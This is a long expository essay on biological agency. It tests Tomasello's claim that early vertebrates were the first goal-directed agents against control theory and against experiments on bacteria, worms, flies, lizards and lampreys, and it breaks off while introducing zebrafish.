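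This account gives even a hurricane a little agency, because its rotating mass directs the eye that forms within it. It also gives a beetle that wanders aimlessly with a shield over its head more agency than one that gets away from the pile. Babcock and McShea welcome this result because they think organisms thrive by giving up some agency to their surroundings. However, by "control" they mean only that changes in one thing reliably show up in another, which requires no reference value or correction. Their theory therefore measures independence from the surroundings more than the pursuit of goals. Other things being equal, a lizard roaming with nothing to guide it would have more agency than one homing in on a cricket, which is the opposite of the ranking Tomasello needs.

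In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) try to separate a system's own organization from an observer's reading of it. In their scheme, an agent condenses its many small-scale events into a few large-scale variables, which then constrain those events. An observer condenses the same events into variables of her own and builds a model from them. This produces an internal gap, between the state the system's organization anticipates and the state that occurs, and an external gap, between how the system works and how the observer models it. An agent uses the internal gap as a signal for correction, much as a control system uses its error.

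Horibe and Suzuki give the example of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a lack of oxygen. Bacteria can evolve to weaken this link if warmth stops predicting a lack of oxygen. A heating controller that forecasts the room temperature and corrects its forecasts also has an internal gap. Horibe and Suzuki would exclude it because people assigned its objective, whereas organisms generate theirs. They would also exclude artificial neural networks, even those that form large-scale variables of their own. These exclusions therefore depend mainly on the distinction between assigned and self-generated objectives, but the bacterium acquired its anticipation through selection over many generations.

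### The homeostat and the robot that recharges itself

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine with four connected units, each with a needle that moved in response to currents from all four. Ashby treated the needle positions as "essential variables", like body temperature, which an animal has to keep within bounds. While the needles stayed near the centre, ordinary feedback held them there. If one strayed too far, a switch in its unit stepped through 25 randomly chosen settings for how the unit responded to the others, until the needles came back. If Ashby reversed a connection so that corrections pushed a needle further out, the switch would step through settings until one worked, whereas most of Hershberger's chicks failed at a similar task.

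The homeostat finds its own way to keep its needles within bounds, but Ashby chose those bounds, and the machine's continued existence does not depend on staying within them. A needle stuck at the end of its range does not damage the wires or the switch. On the self-maintenance view, the homeostat therefore has no norms of its own, however well it adapts.

Success matters more for a robot that has to keep its battery charged. Around the same time as Ashby, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled "tortoises" that returned to a hutch to recharge, and robot vacuum cleaners now do something similar. Such a robot comes surprisingly close to meeting the definition of Barandiaran and colleagues. Driving depends on the battery's charge and on the computing that steers the robot, the computing also depends on the charge, and the charge depends on driving to the dock. Each process would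 stop without the others, and going to the dock keeps them all running.

One reply is that the robot's body survives a flat battery, so its owner can recharge it a year later, whereas nobody can restart a starved lizard. This difference is less clear between robots and living things in general. Tardigrades, tiny animals that live in moss and water, can survive for years in a dried state with no detectable metabolism and revive when they get wet. The definition also refers to processes that run down, not to whether the materials last.

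In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues suggest a better reply. A subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, independent of the agent's current state and organization, acts on the agent as an external constraint. "Return to the dock at 15 per cent" is such a norm. This criterion excludes the robot, but it may exclude too much, because animals also inherit some fairly fixed set points. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this part of their definition is hard to spell out, and whether the robot counts as an agent depends on it.

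### Parasites, parents and inherited goals

Ants infected with the fungus *Ophiocordyceps* leave their usual trails, climb a plant, bite into it and die there, in a place that suits the fungus. The ant's own muscles carry it up, but the climb does nothing to maintain the ant. It therefore seems sensible to treat the climb like the Parkinson's tremor in the table, as a movement that the ant produces but that serves none of the ant's own norms.

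A reed warbler feeding a cuckoo chick is a harder case. It searches for insects, catches them wherever they turn up and carries them to the nest. Only the cuckoo benefits, but the warbler would not keep itself alive by feeding its own young either. If a behaviour must sustain the animal to count as agency, parental care does not count. Because the definition applies to one interaction at a time, Barandiaran and colleagues could say that the warbler is an agent when it eats an insect but not when it carries one to the nest. They could also appeal to their wider idea of self-maintenance, in which a behaviour may sustain a habit or a pattern of brain activity. Feeding the cuckoo and feeding its own young could then both count as agency, but an agent's goals would no longer have to arise from keeping itself *alive*.

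Mating can even kill an animal. *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne 2025, *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*) describes the males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials. In the breeding season they mate so frantically that they become anaemic, suffer liver damage and bleed in the gut, and they die soon afterwards. Males that experimenters keep from mating live longer. The paper also mentions insects that lay their eggs on glass panes and car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. Such an insect has clearly failed at something, but self-maintenance does not explain what, because the insect's own survival is not at stake.

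Natural selection explains why the insect lays its eggs on shiny horizontal surfaces. Doing so worked for its ancestors, because those surfaces were usually water. A theorist who allows selection to set goals can therefore accept the warbler, the marsupial and the insect as agents, but then has to explain why an engineer cannot set goals for a robot. One possible answer is that selection has no purposes, so a goal that comes from it does not serve anyone else's purpose. Tomasello cannot easily use this answer, because it depends on the goal's history rather than on how behaviour is organized.

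### The charge that biological agency is an empty concept

DiFrisco and Gawne criticize the claim that all organisms, with or without a nervous system, have a capacity for goal-directed and self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They reach the more radical conclusion that this concept of agency explains nothing and yields no testable predictions.

Like Abel and colleagues, DiFrisco and Gawne argue that the same behaviour fits many goals. It would be pointless to call death the goal of multicellular organisms, even though they reach it from many starting points and despite many kinds of disturbance. If a stem cell dies before specializing, its behaviour doesn't reveal whether it failed or succeeded. Explaining a result by a goal is circular unless the goal is linked to some detectable feature other than the result. DiFrisco and Gawne conclude that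 goal-directedness is simply adaptation, except in animals whose minds can represent goals.

DiFrisco and Gawne also object to the idea that an organism acts as a whole. No experiment can test this, because nobody can alter the whole organism without altering its parts. Closer study often shows that one part is responsible for what the whole seemed to do. In mammals, for example, one group of brain cells largely controls the body's daily rhythm. They also object to saying that organisms make choices. When glucose runs short, *E. coli* can switch to digesting lactose. They describe this apparent decision as a system moving between two stable states, and a heated fluid can also switch between patterns of flow.

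DiFrisco and Gawne's example of a useless explanation is that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing. This gives an experimenter nothing to measure and does not predict when healing will go wrong. Biologists explain healing by signalling molecules and feedback mechanisms, which natural selection has tuned. DiFrisco and Gawne would keep the word "agency" for humans and possibly a few other animals with complex brains, such as primates. DiFrisco repeated to Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept. If he is right, Tomasello's lizards are probably not agents.

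DiFrisco and Gawne criticize self-maintenance theories less severely than their main target, but the criticism is still serious. They say that these theories define agency by cellular processes that biologists can explain without the concept of agency, so the concept is dispensable. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda sets two requirements for a scientific account of agency: it must locate agency among the causes of things, and agency must be necessary for explanation. Barandiaran and colleagues meet the first requirement better than the second.

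Ball's *A response to 'Biological agency'* is the fullest reply. Ball accepts that some advocates of agency have claimed too much, but he thinks DiFrisco and Gawne make a category error by treating agency as a rival to mechanistic explanation rather than a phenomenon that mechanisms should explain. In his view, asking what agency explains beyond its mechanisms is like asking what photosynthesis explains beyond the absorption of light and the transfer of electrons. Natural selection gave foxes a tendency to chase hares, but whether a particular fox gives chase depends on its hunger, its young and the danger. Any of its responses could have an adaptive origin, so adaptation alone doesn't predict which one it will make. Ball wants a theory of how organisms rank their goals and resolve conflicts between them.

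Ball weakens his case by comparing the fox to a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, and calling both pursuits goal-directed. Phages cannot propel themselves and drift until they bump into a host. The white blood cell in David Rogers's film would have been a better example.

Ball is right that an evolutionary explanation leaves plenty for a theory of agency to explain, but he does not meet the demand for predictions, because nobody has yet built the theory he describes. Control theory already meets part of that demand. DiFrisco and Gawne ask for a detectable feature other than the result, and Powers's test provides one by measuring how strongly a system resists a disturbance. Animals do not generally resist things that postpone their death, so the test would not identify death as a goal. DiFrisco and Gawne have little reason to reject the test, since they rely on feedback mechanisms themselves.

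They could still say that the test detects feedback control and that "agency" is an unnecessary name for it. Bourrat and Barron (2026) argue in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* that goal-based explanations can be useful because they can be shorter than a full account of the mechanism and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. Tomasello's prediction that lizards cannot set aside a tempting option is one such hypothesis, and its truth does not depend on where the lizard's goals came from.

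## Feedback loops in bacteria, worms and flies

In Tomasello's account, early vertebrates were the first goal-directed agents, and the nematode *C. elegans* is not an agent. In emptywheel's summary, the worm moves and food either gets into its mouth or doesn't, whereas a lizard has to find and catch a particular insect. If this contrast is right, the worm should respond to triggers without using a reference value or a comparator. Biologists have studied the control of movement in great detail in the worm, the bacterium *E. coli* and the fruit fly *Drosophila*, so they can often say which part of the organism does what.

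### How a bacterium climbs toward food

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forward for about a second, in what biologists call a run. When some of them reverse, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles, then sets off in a random new direction. The cell cannot aim at food, but it tumbles later when food is increasing, so its runs toward food last longer than its runs away from it.

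The cell detects an increase in food by comparing the current concentration with that of the last few seconds. Food molecules bind to receptors on its surface and lower their activity, which makes the cell tumble less often. Two enzymes act more slowly on the same receptors. CheR adds small chemical tags called methyl groups, which raise the activity again, and CheB removes them. Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, call the result precise adaptation, meaning that receptor activity returns to its earlier level once the concentration stops changing.

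In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed an explanation for this precision. Suppose CheR works at a constant rate R, while CheB acts only on active receptors. If A is the activity and m the amount of methylation, then

dm/dt = R − BA

Methylation stops changing only when A = R/B, whatever the concentration of food. If R = 3 and B = 10, the resting activity is 0.3. When extra food halves the activity to 0.15, CheR still adds 3 units of methylation a second but CheB removes only 1.5. Methylation therefore rises until the activity returns to 0.3.

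*A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* credits Yi and colleagues with showing that this is integral control. Rearranging the simplified equation as dm/dt = B(R/B − A) makes this easier to see, because the error, R/B − A, sets the speed at which methylation changes. The reference value R/B is implicit, like the speed of Watt's governor, because it depends on the balance between two enzymes and no part of the cell represents it. In 1999, Uri Alon and colleagues changed the amount of CheR in living cells. The resting rate of tumbling changed, but the cells still returned to the new rate after a stimulus.

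However, this loop controls receptor activity, not food, as Powers's test for the controlled variable shows. If a researcher adds food evenly throughout the liquid, receptor activity drops and then recovers, but the food concentration stays high and the cell does nothing to lower it. The loop acts only on the cell's own receptors, keeping them sensitive much as an eye adjusts to bright light. According to *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology*, the cell responds to relative changes, so a rise from 10 to 11 units has about the same effect as a rise from 100 to 110.

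Swimming adds a second loop, which runs through the surroundings. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, point out that each change of direction affects what the cell senses next, and that this can hold the receptors away from their resting state. In their example, a cell swimming toward food keeps its receptor activity below 0.3, which prolongs the run. The cell's movement therefore maintains the error that methylation is removing.

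A control theorist could still say that the cell controls how fast food increases, with a reference value so high that the cell rarely reaches it. On that description, the error is large whenever food is decreasing, and the cell responds by trying another direction at random. This is a closed loop, but the cell has no particular food concentration to return to.

Ball reports that some biologists regard bacteria as decision-makers because their behaviour depends on their internal state as well as their circumstances. Methylation is one such state, so two cells at the same concentration will behave differently if one has come from richer water and the other from poorer. But the same is true of a thermostat with separate on and off limits, so this is little evidence of agency.

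### The worm's remembered temperature

A worm does have a value to return to, its preferred temperature. *Japanese studies on neural circuits and behavior of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes the standard experiment. Researchers raise worms with food at a temperature between 15 and 25°C and then put them on a plate with a temperature gradient. The worms crawl toward the temperature at which they grew up and, once near it, follow a line of equal temperature. If the researchers move them to a new temperature with food, the worms come to prefer that temperature in two to four hours. Worms that have spent several hours at a temperature without food disperse from it or avoid it.

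Much of this depends on a pair of temperature-sensing neurons called AFD. When researchers destroy both, worms no longer follow lines of equal temperature and have trouble moving toward warmth or cold, according to *How Caenorhabditis elegans Senses Mechanical Stress, Temperature, and Other Physical Stimuli*. AFD responds to temperature changes only above a threshold, which shifts with the temperatures the worm has experienced over the past three or four hours. AFD therefore seems to store the remembered temperature as well as sense the current one.

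A genetic experiment links the threshold to the worm's behaviour. *Molecular encoding of stimulus features in a single sensory neuron type* reports on worms that lacked a working *pyt-1* gene. When these worms were moved from 15 to 25°C for four hours, AFD's threshold did not adjust properly, and they were much worse than normal worms at shifting their preference toward warmth. Mutants that stayed at 15°C behaved normally, so the mutation impaired the shift in preference and not the ability to find a temperature.

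Researchers disagree about whether the loop corrects errors in both directions. *The role of the AFD neuron in C. elegans thermotaxis* reports that worms above their remembered temperature crawl toward the cold, but that worms below it show no bias toward warmth. But in *Age‐dependent changes in response property and morphology of a thermosensory neuron*, young worms raised at 20°C did move toward 20°C from the centre of a plate at 17°C, while six-day-old adults stayed near 17°C. The two results might reflect different test conditions, but in both cases the worm's behaviour depends on how the current temperature compares with a stored one.

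### The worm's remembered salt concentration

The worm's response to salt gives more direct evidence for a comparator. In *Molecular encoding and synaptic decoding of context during salt chemotaxis*, Hiroki, Yoshitane and colleagues (2022) kept worms with food for about six hours at salt concentrations of 25, 50 or 100 millimolar. They then placed all the worms at the centre of a plate where the concentration ranged from about 30 to 90 millimolar, with 50 at the centre. Worms that had been kept at 100 millimolar moved toward more salt, and those kept at 25 moved toward less.

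A single salt-sensing neuron, ASER, is enough to produce this behaviour. It becomes active when the salt concentration falls. A worm that remembers a higher concentration is then going the wrong way and should turn, while one that remembers a lower concentration should keep going, so the neuron's signal must have opposite effects in the two worms.

Hiroki and colleagues found that the difference between the remembered and the current concentration changes the activity of PKC-1, an enzyme in ASER. When the current concentration is too low, PKC-1 is more active and ASER releases glutamate, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, at a higher steady rate. The next neuron in the circuit has two kinds of glutamate receptor, one excitatory and one inhibitory, with different sensitivities. The background level of glutamate determines which kind dominates when ASER responds to a fall in salt.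 If excitation dominates, the worm becomes more likely to turn.

PKC-1 activity thus works as an error signal, which researchers can set artificially. Worms without working PKC-1 headed for low salt whatever concentration they had experienced, and worms with permanently active PKC-1 in ASER headed for high salt. In both groups, ASER still responded normally when the salt dropped from 50 to 25 millimolar. The worms could sense salt, but the result of the comparison was fixed. This is good evidence that the worm has a comparator, though it occupies only part of one neuron and its connections.

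Slow adaptation alone doesn't explain how food affects a worm's response to salt. ASER's error signal lasts for tens of minutes and fades once the worm has spent long enough at a new concentration, much as a bacterium's receptors settle after a change in food. If the remembered value were only this kind of adaptation, the worm would differ from the bacterium mainly in taking hours instead of seconds. But *Roles of the ClC chloride channel CLH-1 in food-associated salt chemotaxis behavior* reports that worms approach the salt concentration at which they ate and avoid the one at which they starved, so they retain a particular concentration and respond to it according to what happened there.

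Worms correct their course in two ways. They make sharp turns more often when conditions are getting worse, which resembles the bacterium's tumbling. They also curve gradually toward the better side, which a bacterium cannot do. Hironaka and Sumi (2025), in *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis*, simulated the gradual curve with a small network based on the worm's wiring. Changing only the connection from ASER to the next neuron, from inhibitory to excitatory, made the simulated worm prefer lower salt instead of higher.

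The simulation also shows that behaviour reveals little about mechanism. Hironaka and Sumi used an algorithm to search for good networks twice, once freely and once with a connection constrained to match experiments on real worms. The best networks performed almost equally well, scoring 0.855 and 0.877 on an index of success. Only recordings from neurons could rule out the unconstrained network, in which one neuron's activity fell when the salt concentration fell, rather than rising as it does in real worms.

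### A heading comparator in the fly

The fly's comparator is easier to recognize because separate groups of neurons carry the perception, the reference value and the result of the comparison. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) held flies in place above a ball floating on air, so the flies could walk and turn without going anywhere. A bright vertical bar on a surrounding screen moved as the fly turned, as a distant landmark like the sun would. Flies in this setup often walk for hundreds of body lengths at a constant angle to the bar. Different flies choose different angles, so natural selection cannot have fixed the direction.

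The neurons involved are in the central complex, in the middle of the insect brain. One population, called EPG, works like a compass, with a patch of activity that moves across it as the fly turns. A second population, FC2, has a similar patch, which Mussells Pires and colleagues suspected represented the direction the fly wanted to go. To test this, they suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees, as if something had spun the fly around. The EPG activity moved by about 90 degrees, but the FC2 activity on average stayed where it was, and the fly then turned back to its earlier heading. They analysed only trials in which the fly clearly turned back, because in the others its goal might have changed.

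The researchers also set the goal themselves by using a laser to activate FC2 neurons at one of two places about half the structure's width apart, which should correspond to opposite directions. The 16 flies with light-sensitive FC2 neurons tended to take up a steady heading for each place, and the two headings differed by 166 degrees on average. Control flies without the light-sensitive protein did not switch headings this way. The experiment shows that FC2 activity can determine where a fly goes, which a correlation between FC2 activity and heading would not have shown.

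A third population of 24 neurons, PFL3, receives both signals. With angles measured clockwise, Mussells Pires and colleagues model the activity of each cell as

f[cos(H − H₀) + d cos(G − G₀)]

Here H is the fly's heading, G is its goal, H₀ and G₀ are the heading and goal that the cell responds to most strongly, and d is the relative strength of the goal signal. Half the cells promote right turns and the other half promote left turns.

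Adding two inputs does not by itself compare them. Across all the cells on one side, the preferred directions cover the whole circle, so the cosines cancel out. The comparison depends on f, which makes a cell fire disproportionately when both inputs are strong together. Suppose, for simplicity, that f squares its input. Because the wiring shifts each cell's preferred heading to one side of its preferred goal by an angle δ, the total for the right-turning cells then varies as cos(H − G + δ), and the total for the left-turning cells as cos(H − G − δ). Subtracting the second from the first gives a steering signal proportional to

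sin(G − H)

The steering signal is zero when the fly faces its goal. It is positive when the fly faces to the left of the goal, so the fly turns right, and negative when it faces to the right. Mussells Pires and colleagues derived f from recordings of real cells, and their model also gives a steering signal shaped like a sine wave.

A steering signal proportional to the sine of the angle between a fly's heading and its goal would make the fly turn as weakly at 170 degrees as at 10 degrees, since both sines are about 0.17. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, found that flies instead turn quickly when facing almost directly away from their goal. They attribute this to a fourth group of neurons, PFL2, which are most active when the fly faces away from its goal. Artificially activating these neurons made flies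 turn in unpredictable directions and walk backward. PFL2 seems to raise the gain of the loop only when the error is large, which lets the fly correct large errors quickly without overshooting when it is close to its goal.

Mussells Pires and colleagues activated the endings of PFL3 cells on one side of the brain, and flies turned to that side in 92 per cent of trials. Activating a similar type of neuron had no effect on turning. They also gave a memory task to normal flies and to flies with about 10 of their 24 PFL3 cells disabled. Air blew at a fly from a fixed direction for 30 seconds, and the fly turned into the wind. The air then stopped and the bar jumped by 180 degrees. Normal flies usually turned back to face where the wind had come from, and some did so for all six directions tested. The flies with disabled cells did so for between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer directions, depending on the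 comparison. This modest effect is about the size that the model predicts for a partial loss.

Flies with a disabled EPG compass still turned into the wind while it blew, but they could not return to its direction afterward. A rule such as "if the wind is on the left, turn left" is enough for turning into the wind, and this is roughly what Tomasello means by stimulus-driven behaviour. Once the wind stops, the fly has to compare its heading with a remembered one. The same animal can therefore turn in response to a stimulus or in pursuit of a goal, and disabling one group of neurons can remove only the second ability. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* finds that both kinds of signal reach the same steering neuron.

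### What more an agent could need

The table lists the parts of each loop. The bacterium has two rows because one loop adjusts its receptors and a separate loop moves it.

| Behaviour | Perceived variable | Reference value | Comparator | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium adjusting its receptors | Receptor activity | Implicit: the activity at which CheR and CheB balance | No separate one | Adds or removes methyl groups |
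| Bacterium swimming | Change in food over a few seconds | No preferred concentration | Receptors, which combine present food with past methylation | Tumbles sooner or later |
| Worm seeking a temperature | Temperature | Temperature at which it last fed | Probably AFD | Turns, or follows a line of equal temperature |
| Worm seeking a salt concentration | Salt concentration | Concentration at which it last fed | ASER and its connections | Turns more or less often, or curves |
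| Fly keeping a heading | Heading, from EPG | Goal heading, from FC2 | PFL3 | Turns left or right |

If a feedback loop with a stored reference value is enough for agency, worms and flies are agents. Bacteria could still qualify under a different criterion, because swimming toward food helps keep them alive. A worm can compare the present salt concentration with a remembered one using little more than a single sensory neuron, so Tomasello's argument that the worm's 302 neurons are too few for a goal fails, at least if a goal is a reference value.

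To avoid counting the worm as an agent, Tomasello needs a further requirement. The obvious candidate is flexibility, including the ability to hold back, which he already treats as the sign of a goal. *E. coli* does poorly by this standard. It copes with any arrangement of food, but its only response is to change how soon it tumbles.

The fly does much better. In the memory task it first finds a direction by the wind and then returns to it by the bar, a different means to the same end. It also does not correct every error. In the recordings by Westeinde and colleagues, the corrected jumps they analysed made up 157 of 701 jumps of 90 degrees and 91 of 624 jumps of 180 degrees. They suggest that the brain pursues a heading less strongly when exploring is more useful. Some of these flies may have had no goal at the time, so the low numbers are not clear evidence that they were pursuing a goal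 less strongly. The goal signal seems to serve more than one activity. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* reports that before a fly returns to an odour plume, FC2 signals the direction of the plume's edge.

The worm is a borderline case. It has two ways of correcting its course, can learn a new reference value in a few hours, and reverses its response to a place where it starved. It can also rank two cues. In *Phase-dependent preference of thermosensation and chemosensation during simultaneous presentation assay*, worms presented with temperature and a chemical attractant together followed temperature first. However, all of this could come from a small set of inherited rules with an adjustable setting. A worm version of Hershberger's alley would be a better test. A computer could track the worm and change the salt around it so that its usual turns took it further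 from the remembered concentration. If the worm found another way to get there, its behavior would be hard to dismiss as stimulus-driven. But if it kept making the same turns, that wouldn't show that it isn't an agent, since most of Hershberger's chicks did no better and Tomasello would presumably count them as agents.

Tomasello could instead take literally his description of goals as situations that an animal imagines, and require a goal signal separate from perception. The worm would then probably fail, because its remembered values seem to be settings of the neurons that sense temperature and salt. The fly would pass this test more clearly than the flexibility test, because its FC2 neurons continue to signal the goal while its EPG neurons signal that it is facing elsewhere. FC2 neurons carry an explicit reference value that the brain compares with perception, although the memory may be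 stored elsewhere, as Mussells Pires and colleagues acknowledge. Finding out whether lizards or fish have a similar signal would require studying their brains, because their hunting behaviour cannot show it.

The fly therefore meets both requirements, though flies are not on the line leading to humans. The last common ancestor of flies and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago. If insects evolved goal-directed agency separately, Tomasello could still be right that early vertebrates were the first agents on the human line. If the common ancestor already had it, Tomasello has dated the first stage too late.

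## The evidence that early vertebrates were goal-directed agents

Fossils preserve little of what animals did, so biologists infer the behaviour of animals that lived 500 million years ago mainly from their living descendants. If two groups of descendants share a trait, their last common ancestor probably had it, unless each group evolved it separately. If only one group has the trait, the ancestor may have had it and the other group lost it, or it may have evolved after the two groups split.

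Tomasello credits the first vertebrates with goal-directed agency, but his model species, lizards, represent the first land vertebrates. The oldest known vertebrate fossils, small fish from southern China, are about 518 million years old. Vertebrates with limbs appeared roughly 150 million years later. The ancestors of lizards and mammals separated about 320 million years ago, so a trait that lizards share with mammals is evidence about an animal that already lived on land.

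Lampreys and bony fish bear more directly on the claim because their lines branched off earlier. Lampreys are jawless, eel-shaped fish, many of which feed by clamping onto other fish. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* dates their split from the line leading to mammals to around 560 million years ago. That date is earlier than the oldest vertebrate fossils, but a group is usually older than its first known fossil.

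| Living animals | Approximate split from the line to mammals | Ancestor that a shared trait points to |
|---|---|---|
| Lampreys | 560 million years ago | The ancestor of all living vertebrates |
| Zebrafish | 430 million years ago | An early bony fish |
| Lizards | 320 million years ago | An early land vertebrate |

None of these animals is an ancestor, and each has changed since the split. Researchers who study dinosaurs face the same problem. Tet Zoo's *The Continuing Debate on Dinosaur Cognition* (2026) quotes a 2024 article by Caspar and colleagues, who concluded that living birds and crocodiles leave scientists in "a rather suboptimal position" to infer how other dinosaurs thought. The ancestor that Tomasello's argument depends on lived about twice as long ago as the common ancestor of birds and crocodiles.

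Lizards still matter to Tomasello's theory because it implies that they have only one tier of control. If lizards can weigh two options, as squirrels supposedly do, then intentional agency either began before mammals or evolved more than once. In a passage that emptywheel quotes, he already accepts repeated evolution for birds, writing that crows and parrots almost certainly evolved executive control separately from mammals.

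### Lizards that open food wells

The biologists Manuel Leal and Brian Powell ran the best-known experiment, which is reported in full in Powell's doctoral thesis, *A Comparative Study of Habitat Complexity, Neuroanatomy, and Cognitive Behavior* (2012). They caught six *Anolis evermanni*, a tree-dwelling lizard from Puerto Rico that normally watches for moving prey and strikes it from above. Once a day, for up to 15 minutes, each lizard had access to a platform with two wells. One well held a dead larva under a tight-fitting plastic disc. The larva did not move, and striking the disc from above did not shift it.

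Four of the six lizards learned to open the well. They needed 19, 19, 36 and 39 trials to reach six successes in a row. Some bit the edge of the disc from the side, and others pushed it away with their snouts, which nobody had seen this species do while hunting. The two that failed kept striking from above.

Leal and Powell then covered both wells and put the larva under the blue disc. The four lizards chose it over a yellow disc, and later over a disc with yellow and blue rings, with one mistake in 49 trials. They had already spent weeks getting food from under the blue disc, so they only had to keep choosing it. When the researchers moved the food to the ringed disc, two lizards learned the reversal, after 64 and 65 trials. The other two never tried the ringed disc and eventually stopped responding.

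Opening the wells is good evidence of flexibility in Tomasello's sense. Lizards cannot have evolved to open plastic lids, and the successful animals replaced a movement that failed with one that worked. The videos of hunting lizards could not provide this kind of test.

Critics thought Leal and Powell had read too much into the results. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2011) argued for a simpler interpretation in *On the flexibility of lizards' cognition*. According to Susan Milius in *Science News*, Kacelnik also pointed out that fish, flies and bees can learn to tell two signals apart and to reverse their choice.

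A lizard could learn a reversal through go/no-go decisions alone. When the blue disc stops yielding food, the lizard's tendency to approach it weakens, and eventually the lizard tries the other disc. It never has to compare the two. An animal that had grasped the rule "if one disc stops yielding food, try the other" should reverse faster each time, as rats often do.

Powell's later experiment allows a small test of this. He used 19 more males from three *Anolis* species and fitted the discs more loosely. Twelve got as far as the covered well, and ten of those opened it. Seven of the ten learned a first reversal, and three *A. evermanni* completed five reversals in a row. Those three averaged about 22 trials on both the first reversal and the fifth, which suggests that they learned each reversal from scratch, though three animals are too few to be conclusive.

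The failures are harder to interpret. Two *A. cristatellus* never took a live larva from an open well six times in a row, despite more than 220 trials each, but they may simply have been afraid of the platform.

### Lizards at a transparent barrier

Tomasello's test of whether an animal compares options is to put a strong temptation in the way, such as a toy behind glass. Storks and Leal, in *Thinking outside the box* (2020), gave a similar problem to wild *Anolis sagrei* in the Bahamas. They tethered a live maggot inside a half-cylinder with open ends and a transparent middle section, and placed it within a metre of the base of the lizard's perch. A lizard that ran straight at the maggot hit the plastic. To get the food, it had to go in through one end.

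Twenty-three lizards first learned to take maggots from the apparatus without its middle section. Seventeen of them then took part in at least seven trials with the barrier in place, and nine solved the problem, defined as getting the maggot in seven of eight consecutive trials. Storks and Leal counted an error each time a lizard put its snout against the outside of the barrier. They estimated that lizards made about six fewer errors in their last trial than in their first, with a large standard error of about three.

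Several lizards learned to set aside a salient option, which counts against the simplest prediction from Tomasello's theory, that animals with one tier will always fail to do this. But the lizards may have learned a routine such as "run to the left end", which would make the correct route a strong option in its own right. Van Horik, Beardsworth and colleagues (2019) raised this concern about such tests in *Response learning confounds assays of inhibitory control on detour tasks*, and investigated it by training pheasant chicks to use particular movements. Of the nine successful lizards, five favoured one side, one favoured an entrance with a particular pattern, and three had no preference.

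A better test would block one end of the cylinder in plain view of the lizard and vary which end is blocked from trial to trial. A lizard following a routine would then fail about half the time, whereas one that compared the two routes before moving could succeed from the first trial.

More recent work gives little reason to expect lizards to do well. *Lizards and tortoises show evidence of low inhibitory control* (Santacà, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) bases its conclusion on a similar cylinder test. However, low scores can have several causes, and *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a 2025 review, lists confounding factors for each common task. The review also treats the A-not-B task, which Tomasello uses with infants, as a simplified form of reversal learning. By this comparison, Leal and Powell's lizards resembled young infants when they kept returning to the blue disc.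 But the infants had watched the toy move, while the lizards could discover the change only by trying.

An increase in speed can also be misleading evidence of learning. Bezzina, Amiel and Shine (2014), in *Does Invasion Success Reflect Superior Cognitive Ability?*, trained two species of Australian skink to find food in a maze. Both species got faster, but they turned the wrong way as often at the end as at the beginning. The whole improvement came from spending less time frozen, and freezing is the only form of inhibition that Tomasello thinks an animal with a single tier can have.

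The lizard experiments therefore support goal-directed agency in the loose sense and are compatible with go/no-go control. In every experiment, the lizards could have behaved as they did without imagining two actions and comparing their results.

### What lampreys share with mammals

Biologists have done almost no behavioural tests of this kind on lampreys, but they can compare lamprey brains with those of mammals. The most relevant structures are the basal ganglia, connected clusters of cells deep in the brain that help determine which movement an animal makes. Their output cells fire constantly, which inhibits the brain's movement centres. One pathway through the basal ganglia releases a movement by silencing some of these cells, while another strengthens the inhibition.

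In 2011 Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues reported that lampreys have the same arrangement. After tracing the connections between the cell groups and recording from individual cells, they concluded that the circuit had persisted for more than 500 million years. *The Dopamine D2 Receptor Gene in Lamprey, Its Expression in the Striatum* likewise states that researchers have identified all the components of the basal ganglia in lampreys. However, two groups of output and relay cells that are separate in mammals are mixed together in lampreys and birds.

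Lampreys also have the cells that supply the basal ganglia with dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from rewards. *The Dopaminergic Control of Movement* concludes that this system arose early in vertebrate history and helped animals evaluate their actions. It describes the lamprey's repertoire of behaviors as small, mainly swimming, steering, foraging and controlling body position.

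Both jawless and jawed vertebrates have this basal ganglia circuit, so the common ancestor of all living vertebrates very probably had it too. This supports part of Tomasello's account, because an animal with several goals needs some way to choose which one to act on. It is weaker evidence that early vertebrates had goals at all, since the basal ganglia could equally well choose between responses that stimuli trigger directly, without comparing the animal's current situation with a goal.

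A lamprey has a comparator for its posture. It keeps its back upward as it swims, and when it rolls to one side, nerve cells running from the brain to the spinal cord become more active on the opposite side. In 2000 Pavel Zelenin and colleagues fixed a lamprey to a platform that let it make swimming movements but prevented it from righting itself. They recorded these cells' signals on the left and right sides and used the difference to drive a motor that rolled the animal toward the side with the stronger signal. The motor brought the lamprey back upright from any starting position.

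When researchers shone light into one eye, the lamprey settled at a tilt because the light had changed the balance between left and right, which changed the reference value. This is convincing evidence of feedback control in a lamprey, but the reference value is implicit, as it is in Watt's governor. Tomasello would probably class keeping its balance with regulating body temperature. Nobody has shown as clearly how a lamprey steers toward its prey.

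### Zebrafish in virtual reality

Zebrafish are small freshwater fish whose larvae are transparent, so researchers can watch activity across much of the brain while the animal behaves. When a larva sees the ground moving, it tends to swim in the same direction. In a stream, this keeps the fish from drifting, because a current that carries it backward makes the stream bed seem to move forward.

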